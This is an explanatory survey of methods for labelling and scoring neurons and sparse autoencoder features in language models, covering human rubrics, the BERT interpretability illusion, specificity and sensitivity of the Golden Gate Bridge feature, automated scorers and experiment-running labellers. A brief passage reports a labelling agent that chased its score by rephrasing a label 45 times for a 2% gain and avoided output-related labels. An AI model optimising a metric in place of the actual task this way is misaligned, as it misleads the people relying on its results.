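| How well the tokens the unit promotes fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether the size of the effect separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

The points add up to 15, but the highest possible score is 14, because a unit with full marks for the tokens it promotes has no misfits among them and so can't earn the extra point for separating misfits.

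The annotator, Adam Jermyn, was one of the paper's authors. He worked blind and scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature interval scored 12. The team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they admitted this was very subjective. Within features, intervals with stronger activations fitted their interpretations better than weaker ones.

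A gap between 0 and 12 is too wide to be explained by the small sample. The absolute score of 12 is less certain because it rests on the judgement of one person, who had also helped to write the rubric, and nobody knows how far a second annotator would have agreed. Weak activations usually far outnumber strong ones, but the scheme weights all intervals equally, so one near the maximum with a handful of tokens counts as much as one near zero with thousands. The median score therefore describes the fit at a typical level of activation. A typical token that activates the feature does so more weakly, and the fit there is probably worse.

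Other human studies have relied more on the highest activations. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which compared two autoencoder designs, used more raters, with five for 150 features of one model and seven for 192 features of another. The raters did not know which autoencoder or layer a feature came from. They answered yes, no or maybe to whether some explanation fitted the feature's behaviour, "in particular for its highest activating examples". A "yes" is a weaker claim than a high score from Jermyn, because raters could give it to a feature like the cat-and-car unit.

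### The same neuron on different texts

The ranking also depends on which texts are ranked. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave the clearest early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model that researchers often use to turn a sentence into a list of numbers. The team took the 768 numbers from the model's final layer, treated each as a neuron, and looked for the sentences that activated it most.

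Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning when tested on questions from the website Quora. The sentences that activated it most asked what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant. In the same model, the neuron's top sentences from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Its top sentences from a collection of novels were about people taking out objects, including a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie. Someone who saw only one of these collections would have had no reason to doubt their label for the neuron.

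To find out how common this was, the team used four collections totalling 624,712 sentences: the Quora questions, the novels and two sets from Wikipedia. They showed annotators groups of ten sentences, with each group drawn from a single collection. Some groups held the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, some held the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and the rest held sentences picked at random. Two annotators judged each group, knowing which collection it came from but not whether the sentences were top activations or random picks.

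| Ten sentences shown | Number judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The top sentences nearly always shared a property, but that property changed with the collection. Across the four collections, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

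The result for random directions is a bigger problem for the method, because their top sentences looked as meaningful as those of real neurons even though nothing in BERT's training singles these directions out. A shared theme among a unit's top ten sentences is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the unit to represent that theme.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. First, the collections occupy such different parts of BERT's activation space that a simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore lie in a different region for each collection. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together in that space. The top ten sentences for a direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a theme whether or not the direction itself represents anything. Third, the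 six annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 groups, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 groups.

The team also tested whether a few unusual sentences caused the illusion. Among the Quora questions, the 1% that lay furthest from the rest accounted for 48% of all top activations, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was among the top ten for 56 different neurons. But the illusion persisted when the team removed the most distant 1% or even 10% of the sentences.

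Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning across all four collections. For 915 common tokens, the team sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the token became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in about 1.7% of cases. Within a single collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed one, but only 1.9% did so in all four. Most trends found in one collection therefore don't hold in all of them, though 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce in four collections at once.

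The experiment used one model's summaries of whole sentences, and each collection was narrow. Later studies of single tokens in large, mixed collections should be less exposed to the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) defends its own results on these grounds. It used the Pile, a collection assembled from many smaller datasets, and the top examples for each neuron it studied came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reached its maximum in only one kind of text. In a varied collection, a neuron's other meanings appear somewhere in the ranking, but a researcher who reads only the top 20 passages may miss them.

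### How far the Golden Gate label holds

Checking a label across a unit's whole range of activations measures how specific the unit is to the labelled concept. For a few concepts, a program can do this. Bricken and colleagues used the Arabic-script feature in their small model because software can recognise Arabic characters. Arabic made up only 0.13% of the tokens in their data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The figure was 98% for activations above 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so weak activations still carried some information about the script.

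Such programs make mistakes too. For a feature that responds to DNA sequences, Bricken and colleagues used a program that counted text as DNA only if it was a string of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the sampled cases where the program's result didn't match the feature's activation, the text did contain DNA, but in a format the program missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. Relying on the program alone would have made the feature look less specific than it was.

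No simple program can recognise every reference to the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family as Sonnet, to rate roughly 1,000 activations of the feature from 0 to 3. A score of 3 meant that the feature cleanly identified the text that activated it. A 2 meant that the text was only loosely related to the label or that the relevant part was nearby. A 1 meant that the connection was vague or far from the activating token, and a 0 meant that the whole passage was irrelevant.

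The passages that activated the feature most strongly were essentially all references to the bridge. As activation weakened, the passages began to include similar bridges, other monuments and other tourist attractions. The three other features that Templeton and colleagues tested in this way also became less specific at weaker activations, although the researchers had picked all four for being easy to interpret.

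They suggest several explanations, which have different consequences for the label. The activation's strength might reflect how confident the model is that the bridge is present, or how central the bridge is to the passage. In either case, the label would be right, and a reader would only need to know that a weak activation means "perhaps" or "something similar". Alternatively, the autoencoder might have failed to separate the bridge from its neighbours, or other features might be interfering. The label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations. The ratings fit all of these explanations.

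*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on LessWrong, objects to naming the Golden Gate Bridge feature after its top examples at all. It argues that, by Anthropic's own rubric, the median text that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge. It compares the label to calling water "the drowning liquid", a name that is accurate only in extreme cases. The post makes a similar point about Anthropic's experiments on the feature's effects. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activation, Sonnet began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This is impressive confirmation of what the feature does when it is very strong, but it doesn't show what the feature does at a tenth of its maximum.

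Templeton and colleagues were not very concerned about the weak activations, since the largest ones have the most effect on the model's behaviour. One reply to the post turns this into a different measure, in which each activation counts in proportion to its strength $a$:

$$\text{weighted specificity} = \frac{\text{sum of } a \text{ over tokens where the concept is present}}{\text{sum of } a \text{ over all tokens}}$$

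The choice of measure can greatly change a feature's specificity. For example, a feature might be active on 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 10 on 100 tokens in text about the bridge and 0.5 on 900 tokens in text about something else. Counting tokens gives a specificity of 10%, while weighting them by activation gives $1000/1450$, or 69%.

Both numbers are correct, and the choice between them depends on what the label is for. The weighted figure is better for describing what the feature mostly contributes to the model's computation. The other is better for someone who wants an alert whenever the model is processing text about the bridge, because it shows that they would get nine false alarms for every true one unless they ignored activations below some threshold.

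### Silence on the right inputs

All these tests start from inputs on which the unit is active. They can't reveal how often the concept appears while the unit stays silent, which is a matter of sensitivity. The two quantities are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \text{specificity} \times \frac{P(\text{unit active})}{P(\text{concept present})}$$

Suppose a concept is present on one token in 1,000, and two units both have perfect specificity for it. The first is active on one token in 1,000, so its sensitivity is also perfect. The second is active on only one in 10,000, so it misses 90% of the concept's occurrences. The two units could still have the same top 20 passages, the same label and the same specificity scores. Bricken and colleagues' rubric would not distinguish them either, because none of its items covers inputs on which the unit is inactive.

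Real features have such gaps. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes a feature that is active only on some apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction of "s" as the next token, which suggests that the feature may represent apostrophes that come before an "s". The Arabic-script feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic for "the", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places.

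Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because it requires a fair sample of everything the label covers. Templeton and colleagues made only a basic check of the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which was strongly active on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages. This shows that the feature isn't tied to English, but these sentences are such clear examples of text about the bridge that the check didn't test less obvious references.

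Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, a collection of preliminary results, reported a more demanding test. Turner, Jermyn and Batson asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to rate 160,000 snippets of text from 0 to 10 for their relevance to each of the four concepts that Templeton and colleagues had tested. They then checked whether the matching feature was active anywhere in the highest-rated snippets. Too few snippets were about the Golden Gate Bridge to give a result. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not activate on text about their concepts. For instance, the brain sciences feature did not activate anywhere in a passage on how scar tissue blocks the growth of nerve fibres, which Claude had rated 10, and the tourist attractions feature did not activate on a description of Angkor Wat.

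These failures could come from the label or from the feature. "Brain sciences" may be too broad a name for a feature whose top examples are largely about neuroscience books and courses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, removed this ambiguity by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activated it, ten of them from the top of its activation range, and asked the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the fraction of the new passages that activated it.

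They applied this to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 (6%) were active on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 of them on no more than a fifth. Interpretability and sensitivity were weakly correlated (0.24).

Low scores could also have meant that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. To test this, the researchers showed human judges 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature, next to passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the real examples, compared with 83% for a control group of genuine activating passages. This is good evidence that most of the gaps are real, though a few may not be. Of the eight highly interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero, three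 may have scored zero because the new passages opened with the key words and gave the model no context.

The 6% is probably an underestimate for autoencoder features in general. Tian and colleagues could test only features that were active at least 15 times in 2 million tokens, and they dropped those that often stopped responding when the surrounding text was cut short. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled. The excluded features were rarer or depended on longer context, and may well be less reliable.

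The two studies also measure different things, which helps explain why Anthropic's features did so much worse. Tian and colleagues tested each feature on close imitations of its own examples, while Anthropic tested features on everything their labels covered. A feature whose label is broader than what it detects can pass the easier test and fail the harder one. Tian and colleagues saw signs of this in early trials. Their automated descriptions of features were sometimes too general, and giving GPT-4.1-mini a description as well as the examples made the new passages less likely to activate the feature.

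Mean sensitivity was lower in larger autoencoders. It was between 0.92 and 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features, and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. Peng and colleagues found that the feature for words beginning with "a" lost its gaps again in the largest autoencoders, but this need not conflict with the lower average, because they followed only the best feature for one concept. Tian and colleagues averaged over all the features they could test, including many that have no counterpart in a smaller autoencoder. They also found that, among autoencoders of the same size, sensitivity was higher in those that allowed more features to be active at once. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' work, and is what one would expect if many gaps come from limiting active features too strictly.

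## How language models write and score labels

A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need around 1,400 working years to label all 34 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder, so researchers give most of the work to language models. One model, the labeller, reads passages that activate a unit and writes a label. Another model, the scorer, gets the label and some new passages, but not the unit's activations, and predicts where the unit is active. The closer the predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

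### Labelling every neuron in GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). The project grew out of Cammarata's idea of asking GPT-4 to explain neurons. GPT-4 both wrote and scored the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the steps in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a given neuron most, along with the activations on their tokens. GPT-4 wrote a short label. A separate copy of GPT-4 then read only the label and some text, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. This is called simulation, and the simulation score is the correlation between the predicted activations $p_i$ and the true ones $a_i$:

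$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \,\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are the two averages. Suppose the true activations on a five-token passage are (0, 0, 8, 2, 0) and the scorer predicts (0, 0, 10, 0, 0). Both average 2, and the score is

$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The scorer missed the weak activation on the fourth token, but this lowered the score by only 0.03. Predicting (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) would also have scored 0.97, because correlation ignores overall scale. The position of the peak matters much more. If the scorer had put the 10 on the fourth token instead of the third, the score would have been exactly zero.

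A label can predict a neuron's activations well and still miss what matters to the rest of the network. To test for this, Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's activations inside GPT-2 with the predicted ones and measured how much the model's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D(\text{predicted activations})}{D(\text{average activation})}$$

$D$ is the average distance between the model's normal next-token probabilities and the ones it produces with the substitute activations. A score of 1 means that the predicted activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means that they work no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Running this test on every neuron would have taken a lot of compute, so the team mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

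Most of the labels were poor. OpenAI released labels and scores for all 307,200 neurons, but only just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) had labels that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. More capable labellers wrote better labels, but even GPT-4's were worse than people's. Scores also fell sharply as the subject model grew.

Scores were low partly because the units being labelled were neurons. In a further experiment, the team started from a random direction in activation space, asked GPT-4 to label it, adjusted the direction to match the scorer's predictions more closely, and repeated these steps. In layer 10, the resulting directions scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's neurons. This shows that the layer contains directions that are easy to describe, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-2 uses them, because the procedure searched for directions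 that would score well.

Both averages are calculated over a mix of strongly activating and random passages. Most neurons are rarely active, so random passages alone would contain too little activity to test a label. But the mix includes few weaker activations, where a unit's other meanings tend to appear.

### Detection, fuzzing and purity

Simulation is slow because it needs a number for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that it also measures the wrong thing. An autoencoder feature is inactive on nearly all text, so they think a label should mainly help a reader tell where the feature is active. They introduced two scores that test this and need less compute.

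In detection, the scorer reads the label and a mixture of passages and decides whether each one activates the unit. A common way to summarise the answers is the AUC, the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher rating than a random non-activating one, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers this is simply an average of two rates:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac12\,(\text{share of activating passages accepted} + \text{share of non-activating passages rejected})$$

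Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect answers give 1.

Fuzzing tests a label on individual tokens. The scorer sees passages in which some tokens are marked, either those that activated the unit or others, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

Purity, a score from the FADE evaluation framework, measures how consistently the passages that activate a unit most strongly express the labelled concept. The scorer rates each passage 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the concept, and the researcher discards the 1s as ambiguous. The researcher then ranks the remaining passages by the unit's activation, strongest first. For each passage that expresses the concept, the researcher calculates the share of passages up to and including that one that express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four passages express the concept, the shares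 are 1, 1 and 3/4, and purity is about 0.92.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Writing the labels was cheaper, at about $200 for a million features.

The scores can differ because they measure different things. The label "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked link is easy, but the label doesn't specify which parts of the link activate the feature. Another label, which described verbs that connect a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. It identified the right kind of word, but such words appear in too many passages for the label to show which passages activate the feature. Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing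 scores and 0.44 with detection scores.

The passages shown to the labeller also affect the label. Labels based only on a feature's top activations tended to be precise but too narrow. One described buffers that separate or protect things, and scored 0.74 on detection. When the labeller saw passages from the feature's whole activation range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy to the label, and the score rose to 0.93. But a wider range can also hide the pattern. For a feature about food and leftovers, the label based on top activations scored 0.89, while the label based on the whole range described little more than common grammatical words and scored 0.54.

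### The "famous bridges" label

A label can get a perfect score and still be wrong about most of what it covers. A cleaner version of Sonnet's Golden Gate Bridge feature would be active only on text about that bridge. If the labeller called it "famous bridges", a detection test with ten passages that activate the feature and ten random ones would still give an AUC of 1. The scorer would accept the first ten because they are all about a famous bridge, and reject the random ones because they are about subjects such as football and tax law.

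Replacing the random passages with ten about the Brooklyn Bridge, Tower Bridge and other famous bridges lowers the AUC to ½(1 + 0) = 0.5, the same as guessing. The feature is inactive on all ten, but the scorer accepts them because they fit the label.

The label has perfect specificity, because a famous bridge is present whenever the feature is active, but poor sensitivity, because the feature is inactive on almost every famous bridge. Random passages rarely reveal the poor sensitivity. If one passage in 10,000 mentions some other famous bridge, a sample of ten has about a 0.1% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has about a 1% chance.

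Fuzzing would not catch the error, because the scorer only has to decide whether the marked words in a passage are about a bridge. Purity would fall only if the sample happened to include other bridges. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own method. Most features are active on less than 0.1% of the data, so random passages cannot show whether a feature responds to a word everywhere or only in a particular context. They expect the problem to worsen as autoencoders grow and their features become more specific.

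### One label for 101 features

Broad labels also make features hard to tell apart. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features from two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, that human experts had labelled for an earlier study. The experts used only 235 different labels. The most common, "plural nouns", covered 101 features, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other.

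McCann measured the loss in bits. Picking out one of 722 features takes $\log_2 722 \approx 9.5$ bits. The labels supplied 6.65 bits on average and left 2.85, the same uncertainty as a choice among about seven equally likely features.

Some of this sharing is harmless, because the 101 features come from two models and several parts of each, and both models can have a feature for plural nouns. The collection is also far from a random sample. Its 15 most common labels are all about singular and plural forms or the words "he" and "she", and McCann notes that many of the Gemma features come from the same conceptual area. The 82% is therefore not an estimate for a whole autoencoder.

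But the experts' notes show that some of these features differ. For example, they describe one "plural nouns" feature as active in algebra and another as active in several languages. Anyone who read that a model "uses its plural-noun feature" would not know which feature was meant.

McCann also proves that when a detection score is calculated only from a feature's label and from which passages activate the feature, two features with the same label that are active on exactly the same test passages must get the same score, because the inputs to the calculation are identical.

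McCann accepts that the assumption is very strong. If two features are active on exactly the same test passages, no description of those passages could distinguish them, so sharing a label is hardly a mistake. A shared label is more worrying when the features are active on different passages, such as plural nouns in algebra and plural nouns in other languages. "Plural nouns" could score well for both if the comparison passages are random text, just as "famous bridges" did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. This failure comes from the choice of comparison passages, so detection could expose it by using passages that activate one feature but not the other. McCann proposes a score based on such pairs.

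McCann expects language models' labels to collide at least as often as the experts' did, but didn't test this. Exact repeats may well be rarer, because the experts' labels averaged three words and language models often write a full sentence. But differently worded labels can still mean the same thing, as those for the five coffee features did.

### How much a score depends on the set-up

If a score measures how well a label describes a feature, it should be much the same when someone repeats the measurement with different passages. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*. Their subject models were Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, and they aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the procedure at a time:

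- the corpus, using general web text from two collections, Wikipedia and computer code
- the random draw, with five selections of ten passages from the 100 that activated the feature most
- the labeller, either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording of the label, with three paraphrases of each original

Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout. The team measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

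$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores for the same feature. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score every time it is scored. An ICC of 0 means two scores for one feature are no more alike than scores for two different features. Estimates can fall slightly below zero by chance. The team used the convention that 0.75 or more is good and anything below 0.5 is poor.

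| What changed | Subject model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| | Apertus | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Random draw | Pythia | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| | Apertus | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| Labeller | Pythia | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| | Apertus | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
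| | Apertus | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |

Rewording a label barely changed its score except in fuzzing, though this stability may be overstated because the scorer also wrote the paraphrases. Changing the labeller affected scores more, and changing the passages affected them most. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was poor in every comparison across corpora or random draws of passages.

Some of the low reliability across corpora is expected, since a feature for Python code has little to respond to in Wikipedia. But the results were also unstable between the two collections of web text, where this explanation is much weaker. It can't explain the low reliability across the five random draws, because they all came from the same pool of passages.

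For one Pythia feature, five draws led to nearly identical labels. The detection score was 0.65 every time, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Comparing the labels would not have revealed that anything was wrong.

Small samples probably explain much of the instability in detection scores. With ten activating and ten non-activating passages, one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment on Pythia, the standard deviation of detection scores across features was 0.05 to 0.06, so a single answer could move a feature from average to well above average. Paulo and colleagues used 100 passages of each kind, which should give steadier scores.

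The average simulation score over all Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. With more than 200 features, chance differences between passages should change the average by only a few hundredths. Something else that affected all the features probably changed between the draws, which would lower the ICC. It can't be the whole explanation, because a shift common to all features would not change their ranking, and the ranking was unstable too. For simulation, detection and purity, the lists of the ten highest-scoring features from two draws overlapped about as much as random lists would, or less.

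These results matter most when the scores are used to compare autoencoders, as they often are. The team tested three autoencoder designs for each subject model and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. Design accounted for 0% to 15%, depending on the score and the subject model. Corpus and draw together accounted for more than half in seven of the eight combinations of score and subject model. In the eighth, fuzzing on Apertus, paraphrasing alone accounted for 57%. The paper's main text gives somewhat different percentages, but design is a minor source there too.

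The shares depend on what the team chose to vary. Design would have had a larger share if the comparison had included a badly trained autoencoder, and corpus would probably have had a smaller share if it had left out computer code. The team didn't vary the scorer, and they studied only one layer in each model. Even so, if two papers report different average scores for two autoencoders, and each used its own corpus and a single draw, the difference is weak evidence of which autoencoder is better.

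### Labellers that run their own experiments

A stronger labeller doesn't solve these problems by itself. Paulo and colleagues found that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored little better than those from Llama 3.1 70B, and that both scored about the same as a person's. A labeller that sees only activating passages can't discover that the feature doesn't activate on Tower Bridge. It would have to write a sentence about Tower Bridge and check whether the feature activates.

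Bills and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this. They asked GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to its label, measured the neuron's activations on them and had GPT-4 revise the label, which raised the scores. MAIA, a later system that Atkinson and Feucht describe, does something similar for vision models. It generates or edits images, measures how a neuron responds and uses the result to plan its next experiment.

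Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *SAGE*, which labels autoencoder features and uses GPT-5 in every role. SAGE reads ten top activations, proposes four labels and writes a test sentence for each. It measures the feature's activation on the sentence, then accepts, rejects or revises the label, or tries another sentence. Because it can accept more than one label, it can also describe a polysemantic feature.

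Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of labelled features, described one feature in the model Qwen3-4B as detecting negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation on either, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't". The original label was too broad, like "famous bridges", and SAGE's experiments corrected it.

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on randomly chosen features from three models. They measured how often text written from a label activated the feature (generative accuracy) and how well the label predicted activations on existing text (predictive accuracy). SAGE's generative accuracy was 0.11 to 0.55 higher in every layer they tested, and its predictive accuracy was 0 to 0.18 higher. The larger gains were in generative accuracy, which closely resembles SAGE's own method of keeping labels whose test sentences activate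 the feature. A label that is too narrow can also score well on this measure, because every sentence written from it will activate the feature even if many other sentences would too.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) add a check for narrow labels in *From Input to Output*. Their system, DAFI, has a model write one set of prompts that fit the label and another set that are close to it but fall outside. If $A$ is the share of fitting prompts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near-misses that don't, the score is their harmonic mean:

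$$S = \frac{2AB}{A + B}$$

Suppose two of ten prompts written for "famous bridges" are about the Golden Gate Bridge, and the near-misses are about tunnels and ferries. Then $A = 0.2$, $B = 1$ and $S$ is only 0.33. The label "the Golden Gate Bridge at sunset" is too narrow. All its fitting prompts would activate the feature, but so would near-misses about the bridge at noon, so $B$ and $S$ would be zero.

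On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI averaged 91.4% and SAGE 78.3%. The comparison favours DAFI because it revises its labels in response to this score and keeps the best label from up to ten rounds. Its labels averaged 82.1% before any revision, so the experiments added about nine points.

DAFI also changes a feature's activation while the model runs and describes which output tokens become more likely. Among 215 features with good descriptions of both the activating text and the promoted tokens, 71% responded to one thing and promoted another. For example, a feature active on text about tourism promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. A label based only on activating passages would omit this effect on the output. The percentage is uncertain because a language model helped decide which pairs of descriptions counted as equivalent.

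The clearest evidence that experiments may not be enough comes from a LessWrong post by Parkhamchuk and Payne. They first checked 50 labels from Delphi, the software Paulo and colleagues released, and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven described inputs when the feature was about the model's next word, two were wrong, and three were hard to read. They then built a labeller that could write test sentences, search for counterexamples and alter the feature's activation.

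On 27 features, it averaged 81.6% across detection, fuzzing and a score based on text similarity, while Delphi averaged 83.8%. Interpretability researchers who wrote labels by hand with similar tools averaged 67.6%. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the features limit the scores, because many can't be described cleanly in one sentence.

One example suggests that the scorer is also at fault. Delphi's label for a feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while a researcher's label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. Every passage that fits the short label also fits the longer one, and the two extra phrases should be rare in random text, so the two labels would score nearly the same if applied correctly. The scorer, Claude Haiku 4.5, seems to have had trouble applying the more complicated label.

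A labeller that can see its score learns to avoid labels about the model's output, because they do not raise its detection or fuzzing score. Parkhamchuk and Payne's system therefore rarely used its tool for altering activations, and the tool did little for the features it was built for, those whose one-shot labels were most often misleading. On one feature, the system tested four theories and then rephrased its label 45 times, trying to improve its score by 2%, without investigating further.

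InterpAgent, the system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), keeps each hypothesis with its test cases and activations, so that a person can check why it chose a label. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that it is risky to judge such systems by whether they reproduce published findings, because the underlying model may have memorised the published analysis.

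Cost is another limit. Parkhamchuk and Payne's labeller cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times more than the one-shot labels of Paulo and colleagues. At the lower price, labelling 34 million features would cost about $13 million. A simple script, which tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label, beat both Delphi and the experiment-running labeller.

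## What share of units is interpretable, and what moves the number

The scores described so far apply to one label at a time. To sum up a whole model or autoencoder, researchers usually report its interpretable share:

$$\text{interpretable share} = \frac{\text{units that pass a test of interpretability}}{\text{units examined}}$$

Published figures for the share of interpretable neurons in language models range from 0.3% to about 90%. Those two figures come from quite different models, but researchers can also change the share substantially for the same model by changing which units they examine or the criterion for calling a unit interpretable.

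### Which units to count

OpenAI scored every neuron in GPT-2 XL, but most studies score a sample, which can reasonably be drawn in more than one way. Suppose an autoencoder has 1,000 common features, each active on one token in 100, and 9,000 rare ones, each active on one token in 10,000, and that 30% of the common features and 90% of the rare ones pass a test. If every feature is equally likely to be selected, the share that passes is 84%. If the researcher instead picks activations at random and examines the feature behind each one, the share is 35%, because the common features produce 92% of all activations. The 84% figure correctly describes the autoencoder's full set of features, while 35% is closer to what someone would find when trying to explain an ordinary token.

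Small samples add statistical error. If 80 of 100 randomly chosen features pass, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

Some units also drop out of the count because they can't be tested. Tian and colleagues drew 10,000 features but could test only 2,061 for sensitivity. Of those 2,061, 65% had an interpretability score of at least 0.9, which is 13% of all the features drawn. The untested features may or may not be interpretable, so neither percentage is a good estimate for the whole autoencoder.

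Dead features, which never become active, raise the same problem on a larger scale. Templeton and colleagues found that about 65% of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder were dead over a sample of 10 million tokens. If we assume, for illustration, that 80% of the live features pass some test, then only 0.35 × 0.80 = 28% of all features pass it. The table applies the same assumption to all three of Sonnet's autoencoders.

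| Features in the autoencoder | Dead | Share of all features that pass | Number that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 78% | 0.8 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 52% | 2.2 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 28% | 9.4 million |

The interpretable share of all features, live and dead, falls by almost two thirds from the smallest of the three autoencoders to the largest. Yet the live features are equally interpretable in all three, and the number of interpretable features rises more than elevenfold.

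It makes sense to leave out dead features when measuring how well the active ones can be understood, because we can learn nothing about the model from a feature that never activates. Someone measuring how efficiently an autoencoder uses its capacity should include them. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, which would raise the share of all features that pass even if no live feature became clearer.

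Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on how much text the researchers run through the model. A feature that is active on one token in 100 million has about a 90% chance of staying inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. Some features in the dead column could therefore be very rare ones whose meanings nobody has been able to examine.

### What counts as a pass

In OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-2 XL, the choice of standard alone makes a fivefold difference to the share of neurons counted as interpretable. The share was 0.3% with a pass mark of 0.8. Cammarata puts it at about 1.7% by "our most generous measure", which would be around 5,200 neurons.

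The share of interpretable units also depends on how weak activations are treated. Templeton and colleagues observed that setting a feature's weakest activations to zero can make it more specific without adding much to the autoencoder's reconstruction error. A feature that narrowly failed a specificity test might then pass, although the model under study has not changed. Giving stronger activations more weight, instead of counting every token equally, has a similar effect. It raises the specificity of the feature in the earlier example from 10% to 69%, which would take it past a 50% pass mark.

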